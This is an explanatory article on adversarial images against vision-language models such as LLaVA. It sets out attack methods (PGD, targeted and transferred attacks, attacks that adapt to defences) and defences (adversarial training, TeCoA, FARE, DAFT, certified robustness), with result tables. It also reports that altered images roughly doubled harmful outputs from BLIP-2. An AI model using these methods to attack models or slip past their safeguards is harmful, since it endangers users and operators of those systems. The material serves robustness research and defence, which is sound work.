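# Adversarial training and certified robustness for multimodal models: what they guarantee and what they do not

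## What does it mean for a multimodal model to resist adversarial images?

An adversarial image is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known about this weakness in image classifiers for more than a decade. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a 2014 experiment in which faint pixel changes made a classifier label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, have this weakness too. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it still answers correctly when someone alters the pixels within a stated limit.

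Most defenses take one of three approaches. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images. Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes from the image or its features before the model uses them, often with a diffusion model, which generates images from noise. Randomized smoothing answers by a vote or average over many noisy copies of the input. Only smoothing comes with a proof of stability, and the proof is limited to a stated set of changes. The defenses are therefore hard to compare, because a proof and a test result are different kinds of evidence even when both are reported as percentages.

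### From pixels to an answer

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a VLM that feeds image features into a language model and writes text. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model used in many robustness experiments. It consists of a vision encoder that accepts 336×336-pixel images, a small two-layer network called the projector, and the language model Vicuna (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. For an image of 224×224 pixels, an encoder of this type produces 256 lists of 1,024 numbers each, according to *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The projector then converts each list into an image token, which has the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence, as *Comparison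 Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. It then generates its answer one token at a time.

An adversarial image changes the pixels that the encoder receives, and the projector and language model work only with the features the encoder produces. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that in a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder, the features of attacked images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 with those of the clean originals, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. They conclude that attacks harm the model mainly through the encoder.

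The vision encoder is a small target for attackers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) examined four open models in which the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of all parameters. Mei and colleagues point out that developers also pair the same few encoders with many different language models, so an image built against one public encoder may well work on several products.

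LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained so that matching images and captions get similar features. CLIP can also classify photographs without a language model. One writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), encodes the captions and the photograph, and picks the caption whose features are closest to the photograph's. Retrieval works the same way, except that one ranks stored images against a text query, or stored texts against an image. In both tasks the output is a choice from a fixed list, so it is clear when an attack has changed it.

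Free text is harder to score because two correct descriptions, such as "a tank in a field" and "a military vehicle on grass", can differ in every important word. For captions, many researchers use CIDEr, which rewards word sequences that a caption shares with human-written captions (it is not a percentage, and good models score above 100). For questions about images, they count correct answers. Others use a second language model to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Free text also allows a wider range of failures. NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2, an open VLM, an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The model answered "stop" for the original image and "go" for an altered one. A different alteration made it answer "eject", which a stop-or-go system would probably not be designed to handle.

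### The attack as an optimization problem

Write x for the image, p for the prompt and y for the correct answer, a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_T. Training an MLLM means making the following quantity, the loss, small:

$$L(x,p,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the next correct token, given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds the correct answer likely. An attacker turns this around, leaves the model as it is, and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss as high as possible:

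$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, p,\, y)$$

This is an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text in advance and minimizes the loss for that text, under the same limit on δ. The chosen text need not be a false caption. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports tests on the model BLIP-2 in which altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

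The condition under the "max" limits how much the attacker can change the image, since otherwise the attacker could swap in a different photograph. ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The two most important norms in this field are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes.

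"Robust to small changes" has no definite meaning unless the claim specifies the norm used to measure them. For example, a grey image might have three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. One attacker changes every pixel by eight steps, to 108, 142 and 208. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of √(64 + 64 + 64), about 13.9. Another attacker changes only the first pixel, by twelve steps to 112, which is a change of size 12 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows the first attack but not the second, and an ℓ2 budget of 12 does the reverse. A budget in one norm can be converted to the other, but the resulting guarantee can be much weaker on a large image.

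Most papers give ℓ∞ budgets as fractions such as 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales this range to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value of each pixel by at most 8 on the original scale. This limit is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". A sticker on a road sign exceeds the budget because it changes a few pixels a lot, but it may fool the model just as well.

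### What the attacker knows

The budget is one half of a threat model, which states what an attacker may do. The other half is the attacker's knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and any defence in front of it. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must either query the system or build the image on another model and hope it also works on the target.

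Papers define "gray-box" differently. *VideoPure* (2025) and *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) both use it for an attacker who knows the model but does not know about the defence. Malik and colleagues call the same attacker "black-box". Mei and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the vision encoder but not the rest of the model. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the gray-box attacker knows about the defence and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it, which would show how to change each pixel to raise the loss. "Gray-box" results from these papers should therefore not be compared without checking which attacker each paper tested.

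How well a defence appears to work can depend on whether the attacker accounts for it. In one test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), accuracy on altered web-shop pages with JPEG compression was 40.0% against a grey-box attacker, but 8.3% against an adaptive attacker, which took the compression into account.

### A test on four open models

Zini and colleagues recently measured how vulnerable undefended models are. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and used them to attack four open VLMs. The attacks used full knowledge of each model's vision encoder but did not use its language model. The smallest budget was an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, which is somewhat more than the usual 8. Each model described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description still matched.

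| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Attacks almost always made a model lose the content of a picture. Making it describe one particular other picture was much harder, partly because source and target were paired at random, so an attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Some of these attacks still worked, and with this budget Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. The percentages include any mistakes the judging model made, but no plausible error rate would make 93% reassuring.

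The 2% attack success rate against Phi-3.5-Vision could mean that the model is strong or that the attack was weak. Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to targeted attacks, but their result comes from one search that ran for 50 steps on the encoder alone. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted search for 10,000 steps through a whole LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, and their success rate approached 100% on a much smaller sample of images. LLaVA is a different model, though, and may simply be weaker.

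### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

For a given model, norm and budget, we would like to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model answers correctly under every permitted change. There are too many permitted changes to check one by one. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so even the three-pixel image has 4,913 versions. An image of 336×336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, and the number of its permitted versions has over 400,000 digits. Cleverer exact methods do not solve this problem in general; *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the exact computation as intractable.

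What remains is to approach the number from both sides. If an attack finds a harmful change for some image, that image is settled: the model is not robust there. If the attack finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under the attacks that somebody tried, called empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A proof works from the other side. It establishes, for one image, that no change within the budget can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The share of images that the model answers correctly and for which such a proof exists is the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound, because an image without a proof may be perfectly safe all the same. In short:

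certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

(Papers that speak of loss in place of accuracy have the directions swapped: an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, a certificate an upper bound.)

An invented example may help. A model sees 100 images and gets 80 right when nobody has touched them, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Under every attack that the testers can think of, it still gets 60 right. A proof covers 35 of those 60. Forty images are then known failures, 35 are known to be safe, and 25 are undecided. Worst-case accuracy lies somewhere from 35% to 60%. Next year a stronger attack may break ten of the undecided images and bring the upper figure down to 50%, or a tighter proof may cover five more and bring the lower one up to 40%. As long as the model stays the same, the attack figure can only fall and the proof figure can only rise. The 35 stay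 safe, provided that the proof is correct and the software carries it out faithfully. (For randomized smoothing there is a further proviso, since its certificates hold with a high stated probability and not with certainty.)

The LLaVA tests by Malik and colleagues show how loose an upper bound on robust accuracy can be. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model correctly answered 75.5% of questions on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. A single attack at 8/255 reduced that to 26.3%. An ensemble, which tries several accepted answers in turn and applies more effort to images on which earlier attempts failed, reduced it to zero. Both attacks used the same model and budget, so the 26.3% depended on the choice of attack as much as on the model.

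Reported accuracies are sometimes enough to show that an attack missed the worst case. On TextVQA, where the questions concern writing in the image, the same single attack left 6.2% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. The search at 8/255 therefore missed some successful changes that it had found at 4/255. The difference is tiny, but the check needs no new experiments and works on any table that reports results at more than one budget.

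Plain image classifiers provide the easiest real example of a pair of bounds. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a network whose output provably changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. Its clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
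|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

The undecided share more than triples as the budget grows. These budgets are small, since an ℓ2 change of 108/255 is only enough to move one colour value by 108 steps, or all 3,072 values of such a picture by about two steps each. Both columns are estimates from a sample of images. For the LLaVA tests above, with 500 images per dataset, sampling error alone can shift an accuracy by about four points either way.

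Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy only if they refer to the same set of image changes. Lai and colleagues certified a larger version of their network on 42.5% of the pictures for an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. When they attacked that network under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 21.0%. The two results are consistent because the ℓ∞ budget allows changes that the proof did not cover.

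## How does training on clean and adversarial images work?

At each step of adversarial training, the training program alters a batch of images to raise the model's loss on them, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on those altered images. The program has to make new adversarial images each time because changing the weights also changes which alterations raise the loss. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and most versions for VLMs apply it only to the vision encoder.

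### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

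𝔼 is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The attacker solves the "max" inside the brackets, and the defender solves the "min" outside them. The objective covers only changes within the budget ε, so this training does not specifically prepare a model to resist changes outside it.

### One training step

Neither problem has an exact solution that a computer could find for a large neural network, so the training program approximates both. For the attacker's problem it usually uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is climbing, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) One training step goes as follows:

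1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and shift each pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has left the budget. Repeat this a few times without touching the weights.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images.
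4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and go on to the next batch.

As a formula, one round of the second item is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient, which holds one number per pixel value, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a step size of 2 and seven rounds. The table below works through one round with these settings on three invented pixels.

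| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 142 to 158 | 192 to 208 |
| After the random start | 107 | 145 | 198 |
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.02 | +0.003 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After a step of 2 | 109 | 143 | 200 |
| After projection | 108 | 143 | 200 |

Pixel 3 moves as far as pixel 1, although the loss is more than a hundred times less sensitive to it. This makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel's change separately. If the gradient were constant, the best attack would be a single step that pushed every pixel to its limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this single step and needs much less computation than PGD. But the gradient changes as the image moves, so several small steps usually reach a higher loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large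 budget, the networks learned to classify those particular images but had no resistance to PGD.

The weight update treats the attacked images as ordinary training data, even though the worst attack changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. This did not happen with very small networks, which ended up giving every image the same class when trained against PGD.

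### What a low training loss proves

Suppose the program could find the true maximum. A classifier's loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the highest possible loss for an image is below log 2, about 0.69, then q stays above one half under every permitted change, so no permitted change can alter the answer. Similarly, if the average worst-case loss over a set of images were 0.07, at most about 10% of them could have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. In this sense, a low value of the min-max objective is a real guarantee, as Mądry and colleagues say.

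PGD, however, finds a high point of the loss, not necessarily the highest, so the computed loss can be close to zero even when the worst-case loss is large. To see how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses, but acknowledge that isolated higher points may exist. Their own network shows a milder version of the problem. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 50.0% under the seven-round attack used in training to 45.8% when the same attack ran for twenty rounds.

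The procedure produces a low average loss on the perturbations that PGD found for the training images, using the model's weights at each step. It does not guarantee anything about perturbations that PGD missed or about new images. The same limits apply to every variant described below, since they change the loss but still search for perturbations approximately.

### Mixing clean and attacked images

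The min-max objective contains no separate term for clean images, but it does not ignore them. Leaving the image alone (δ = 0) is a permitted change, so the true worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, and pushing the worst case down puts a ceiling on both. Still, a developer may care more about everyday images than the worst case does. Joint training makes that preference explicit with a weight w between 0 and 1:

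$$L_{\text{joint}} = (1-w)\, L(\theta, x, y) + w\, L(\theta, x', y)$$

Here x′ is the attacked version of x. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the purely adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. In between, w determines which of several imperfect models has the lowest joint loss. Suppose model A has a clean loss of 0.2 and an adversarial loss of 2.0, while model B has losses of 0.5 and 1.2. With w = 0.2, the joint loss is 0.56 for A and 0.64 for B, so training favours A. With w = 0.5, it is 1.10 for A and 0.85 for B, so training favours B, which is worse on clean images but better under attack.

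Could a sufficiently good model avoid this choice? Not always. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. (With real photographs one would hope that a dog and a cat are further apart than ε, so the example shows that a conflict is possible and says little about its size.)

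Zhang and colleagues then split the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong anyway. The other, the boundary error, is the share that the model gets right but that an attacker can push across the line between two classes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

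f(x) is the model's output, a probability for each class, and β is a weight, which the paper writes as 1/λ. The term with β penalizes disagreement between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image, and the correct label plays no part in it. The attack changes accordingly: PGD now looks for the image whose output differs most from the clean output. It needs a slight random nudge to get going, because at x itself the disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

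Only the clean term ties TRADES to correct answers. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, the disagreement term rewards it for calling every attacked version a cat as well, and a model that gave one answer to everything would satisfy this term completely. Joint training avoids that oddity because it compares attacked outputs with the correct label. Even so, TRADES did better in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a twenty-round PGD attack:

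| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purely adversarial | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Clean plus adversarial | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

Surprisingly, adding a clean term did not improve clean accuracy here. The difference may not mean much, since Zhang and colleagues retrained the purely adversarial model and got a clean accuracy of 85.5%. A single mixture is also weak evidence of how other weights would perform. For TRADES, they varied the weight, β, on a smaller network. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

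TRADES works less well when there are many classes. It uses the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for clean and attacked images differ, which means summing a comparison of the two probabilities over all classes. According to *THAT* (2021), when there are many classes, most of that sum comes from classes to which the model assigns almost no probability. The paper instead compares the feature vectors of the clean and attacked images. Comparing features suits CLIP even better, because CLIP has no fixed list of classes.

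### TeCoA: matching attacked images to text

CLIP's way of classifying photographs by caption is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on the particular list of classes. *Navigating the Trade-off* reports that standard adversarial training destroys the ability, because it breaks the match between image features and text features. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore brought the text into the loss. In their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), each attacked image should be closer to the caption of its own class than to the captions of the others:

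$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, t_k the caption for class k and t_y the correct one. "cos" is the cosine similarity. This is still the cross-entropy, with similarities to captions as the class scores, so the min-max objective applies unchanged. The training images and labels come from ImageNet.

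Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA with two rounds of PGD and a budget of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that later experiments got better results with ten rounds and a different optimizer, and it adopts those newer settings. The method called "TeCoA" in recent comparisons therefore often differs slightly from the original.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. First, it uses only the ImageNet captions, so training can distort the features of anything that ImageNet has no class for. Second, the cosine does not depend on the length of a feature vector. If the original encoder gives an image the features (3, 4) and the retrained one gives it (6, 8), the cosine between them is 1 and TeCoA's loss is the same for both. But the projector of an MLLM uses the actual numbers, so it would receive vectors twice as long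 as those it was trained on. One could retrain the projector to handle the new lengths, but Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy remedy for the missing captions.

### FARE and Sim-CLIP: holding the features in place

Their own method, FARE, needs neither captions nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, φ_org, and trains a second copy, φ, so that the features of attacked images stay near the features that the original gives to the clean ones:

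$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

In the example above, this loss is (6−3)² + (8−4)² = 25, so a change in length now increases the loss. FARE has no clean term either, but the clean image is again one of the permitted x′, so if the loss is small, the new encoder's features for the clean image must also be close to the original ones.

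This makes it possible to put the encoder into an existing MLLM without retraining the rest of the model. The MLLM's projector and language model were trained on the original CLIP's features, so their inputs barely change if a new encoder produces nearly the same features for ordinary images. In the LLaVA tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, captions for clean COCO photographs scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 109.9 with a FARE encoder and 98.4 with a TeCoA encoder, both trained at 2/255. However, the loss as written compares one vector per image, while LLaVA receives features for every patch, so even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the projector's inputs stay the same.

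For zero-shot classification the argument is tighter. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any caption shifts by no more than

$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\, \|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

If the original feature vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. This inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also covers the features of an attacked image. It would give a robustness proof if we knew the largest distance that a permitted change can cause, but PGD gives only the largest distance it found, which may be smaller.

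Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue that distance is a poor measure of meaning when vectors have many dimensions, and go back to the cosine. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos\left(\phi(x'), \mathrm{sg}(\phi(x))\right) + \cos\left(\phi(x), \mathrm{sg}(\phi(x'))\right)\right]$$

Both feature vectors come from the encoder being trained, with no frozen original, which creates the same risk as the disagreement term in TRADES. An encoder that gave identical features to every image would score perfectly. The marker "sg", for stop-gradient, is meant to prevent this by treating one of the two vectors as a constant when the program computes the weight update. It cannot do so in the formula as printed, because each half contributes the part of the gradient that runs through one of the two images, and together they give exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine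 loss. The encoder more likely avoids collapse because it starts out as a working CLIP and trains for only two passes through ImageNet at a low learning rate.

The same facts probably explain why Hossain and Imteaj could successfully replace LLaVA's original encoder with a Sim-CLIP encoder without retraining anything else. The loss does not keep the features close to the original CLIP's or fix their length. The paper is unclear about the attack used in training, because the printed PGD formula raises the cross-entropy for a true label, although the training discards labels.

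### Adding captions

Several methods train a model on a task while keeping it close to the original. PMG-AFT combines an adversarial task loss with a penalty for predictions that differ from the original CLIP's, as *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. AdvFLYP trains on image-text pairs from the web and keeps both predictions and features close to the original model's.

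Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July, add full captions to a loss like FARE's. Their argument is that attacks on MLLMs exploit the match between image and text, and that "a photo of a dog" says too little about a picture to protect a model that has to describe it. Their method, DAFT, uses the loss

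$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = L_{\text{sem}} + \gamma\, \|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\left(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^+)) + a,\; 0\right)$$

t⁺ is the image's own caption from the COCO collection. t⁻ is the "hardest" wrong caption, meaning the one in the batch whose features are most similar to those of the attacked image. The margin a, set to 0.2, says by how much the right caption should win. If the similarities are 0.31 for the right caption and 0.25 for the hardest wrong one, the caption loss is 0.25 − 0.31 + 0.2 = 0.14, and training still has something to correct. With an easy wrong caption at 0.05, the sum would be negative and the loss zero, so training would learn nothing from the captions. Wang and colleagues tried the easiest caption in place of the hardest, and the resulting model had almost no resistance to attack.

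The weight γ balances captions against the original features. Unlike w in joint training, it does not separate clean from attacked images, because both terms use the attacked image. PGD raises the same combined loss that the weight update then lowers. Wang and colleagues tested values of γ from 0.1 to 5 and chose 0.5, although the differences were small. With LLaVA under attack at 2/255, average accuracy on questions about images was 24.2% with the caption term alone, 29.0% with the feature term alone, which amounts to FARE trained on COCO, and 30.1% with both. Replacing the captions with category labels while keeping the feature term gave 25.9%, which was worse than using no text. In these tests, combining captions and features improved only slightly on FARE, and most of the resistance seems to come from keeping the features close to the originals.

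DAFT, like TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP, attacks only the image during training and leaves the captions unchanged. Extending the inner search to text would take more than adding a term to the loss, because PGD changes each pixel by a small amount, and words are discrete, so they can't be changed that way.

### Leaving CLIP's features behind

Malik and colleagues argue that staying compatible with CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. This is plausible because methods like FARE fix a target for each image in advance, using the original CLIP encoder, which is very sensitive to small changes. Suppose two images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, and the original CLIP gives them features at a distance D from each other. The image halfway between them is a permitted attack on both. FARE therefore trains the encoder to match this image's features to both targets, but they must be at least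 D/2 from one of them. An encoder without fixed targets could give the two original images similar features. Natural photographs are rarely this close to each other, so the conflict must be milder in practice, for instance over fine detail that affects the original features and that a small perturbation can erase.

The alternative is to train a robust encoder on a large scale and build the MLLM around it. AdvXL, as Malik and colleagues describe it, trains the encoder in two stages. The first uses attacked images but otherwise follows CLIP's training on image-text pairs from the web, in which each image should match its own caption better than other captions. The second is adversarial training on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues got their best results with encoders that had gone through only the first stage. These encoders' features differ from CLIP's, so the team had to retrain LLaVA. They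 first trained the projector on image-text pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on questions and instructions with model answers (instruction tuning).

This takes a lot of compute, so they devised a simpler test for choosing an encoder. They fit a single linear map from the robust encoder's features to CLIP's and check whether the mapped features can still be used to classify images zero-shot under attack. AdvXL encoders did much better on this test than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

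Under the strongest attack, captions from LLaVA with a web-trained encoder scored about three times as high as captions with a FARE encoder. Unlike FARE, the web-trained encoder did not have to stay compatible with CLIP's features, but it was also trained on far more attacked images, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Another encoder from the same work, adversarially trained on ImageNet only, did not have to stay near CLIP either. It was a smaller model and did worse than FARE, so removing the constraint is evidently not enough by itself to outperform FARE.

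Malik and colleagues also applied the min-max objective to the whole MLLM. In this adversarial instruction tuning, L is the loss on the full text answer, given the image and the prompt. PGD runs for three rounds with a budget of 4/255, computing the gradient of L through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The weight update then uses only the attacked images, which corresponds to w = 1 in joint training. Five rounds of PGD gave slightly worse results than three, so a more thorough search during training does not always produce a more robust model.

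The effect of adversarial instruction tuning depended heavily on the encoder. It brought a modest further gain with a web-trained robust encoder, but with the ordinary CLIP encoder it lowered the average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the strongest attack. The method worked best when Malik and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the projector and language model. When they trained the robust encoder too, the caption score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

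## How much resistance does adversarial training buy?

An ordinary MLLM fails on nearly every attacked image. Adversarial training lets it keep some of its performance, and how much depends on the encoder and the strength of the attack. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, LLaVA with a web-trained robust encoder kept 43% of its caption score and half of its question-answering accuracy. With a FARE encoder, it kept 15% and 29%, respectively.

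These figures come from the June 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, who put a series of encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B. They measured captions on COCO and Flickr30k and answers on four question sets: VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz (photographs and questions from blind people). They randomly drew 500 images from each set and attacked them in two ways. The single attack uses 100 rounds of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to make one correct caption or answer unlikely. The ensemble targets several correct captions or answers, then attacks the surviving images again.

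The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy in percent for questions, with both attacks at 8/255.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | Single attack | Ensemble | Questions: clean | Single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
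| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

ViT-B/16 is the small encoder trained only on ImageNet. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G went through both stages of AdvXL training, while AdvXLCLIP-L went through only the first, on web images. L, H and G mark sizes from smallest to largest, and AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder.

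### One attack or several

FARE's caption score falls from 39.0 under the single attack to 13.0 under the ensemble, with the same model and budget. Two-thirds of the resistance measured in the first test was therefore resistance to that one attack only. A likely reason is that a photograph has several correct captions. An attack that makes one unlikely may push the model towards another, which still counts towards the CIDEr score.

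A single attack overestimates robustness by a different proportion for each encoder. The ensemble removed 67% of FARE's remaining caption score but only 35% of AdvXLCLIP-L's. On question answering, FARE and AdvXL-H score almost the same under the single attack, at 25.9% and 25.8%, but are seven points apart under the ensemble. A single attack can therefore also rank two encoders incorrectly. The ensemble scores are themselves only upper bounds on robustness.

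Earlier researchers had reported that a much simpler defence, changing the prompt (for example, to warn that the image may be adversarial), made ordinary MLLMs more robust, but they had tested it with only one attack. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble, this benefit also nearly disappeared for the ordinary model.

Poor adaptation of LLaVA to FARE is unlikely to explain FARE's bad results. In an experiment reported in an appendix to the study, the team fully fine-tuned LLaVA's language model around each encoder. With FARE, this recovered some clean performance, raising the caption score to 92.7, but the score under the ensemble was 13.6, about the same as before.

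### Attacks built on a different model

The appendix also covers transferred attacks on COCO captioning at 8/255, where the images were built against another model. The FARE model scored 114.1, close to its clean score, on images built against ordinary CLIP, but 19.1 on images built against FARE. Anyone who tested a robust model only with images made for the ordinary one would wrongly conclude that it was almost immune. Images built against FARE transferred better, reducing the ordinary model's score from 126.5 to 44.9.

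In their study on dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare transferred attacks with direct ones at 4/255. They built the transferred images on OpenFlamingo, another open MLLM with a CLIP encoder, and tested them on LLaVA.

| LLaVA with | Questions: clean | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 55.3% | 43.0% | 0.4% |
| FARE | 48.1% | 47.5% | 23.6% |
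| DAFT | 47.5% | 48.1% | 24.5% |

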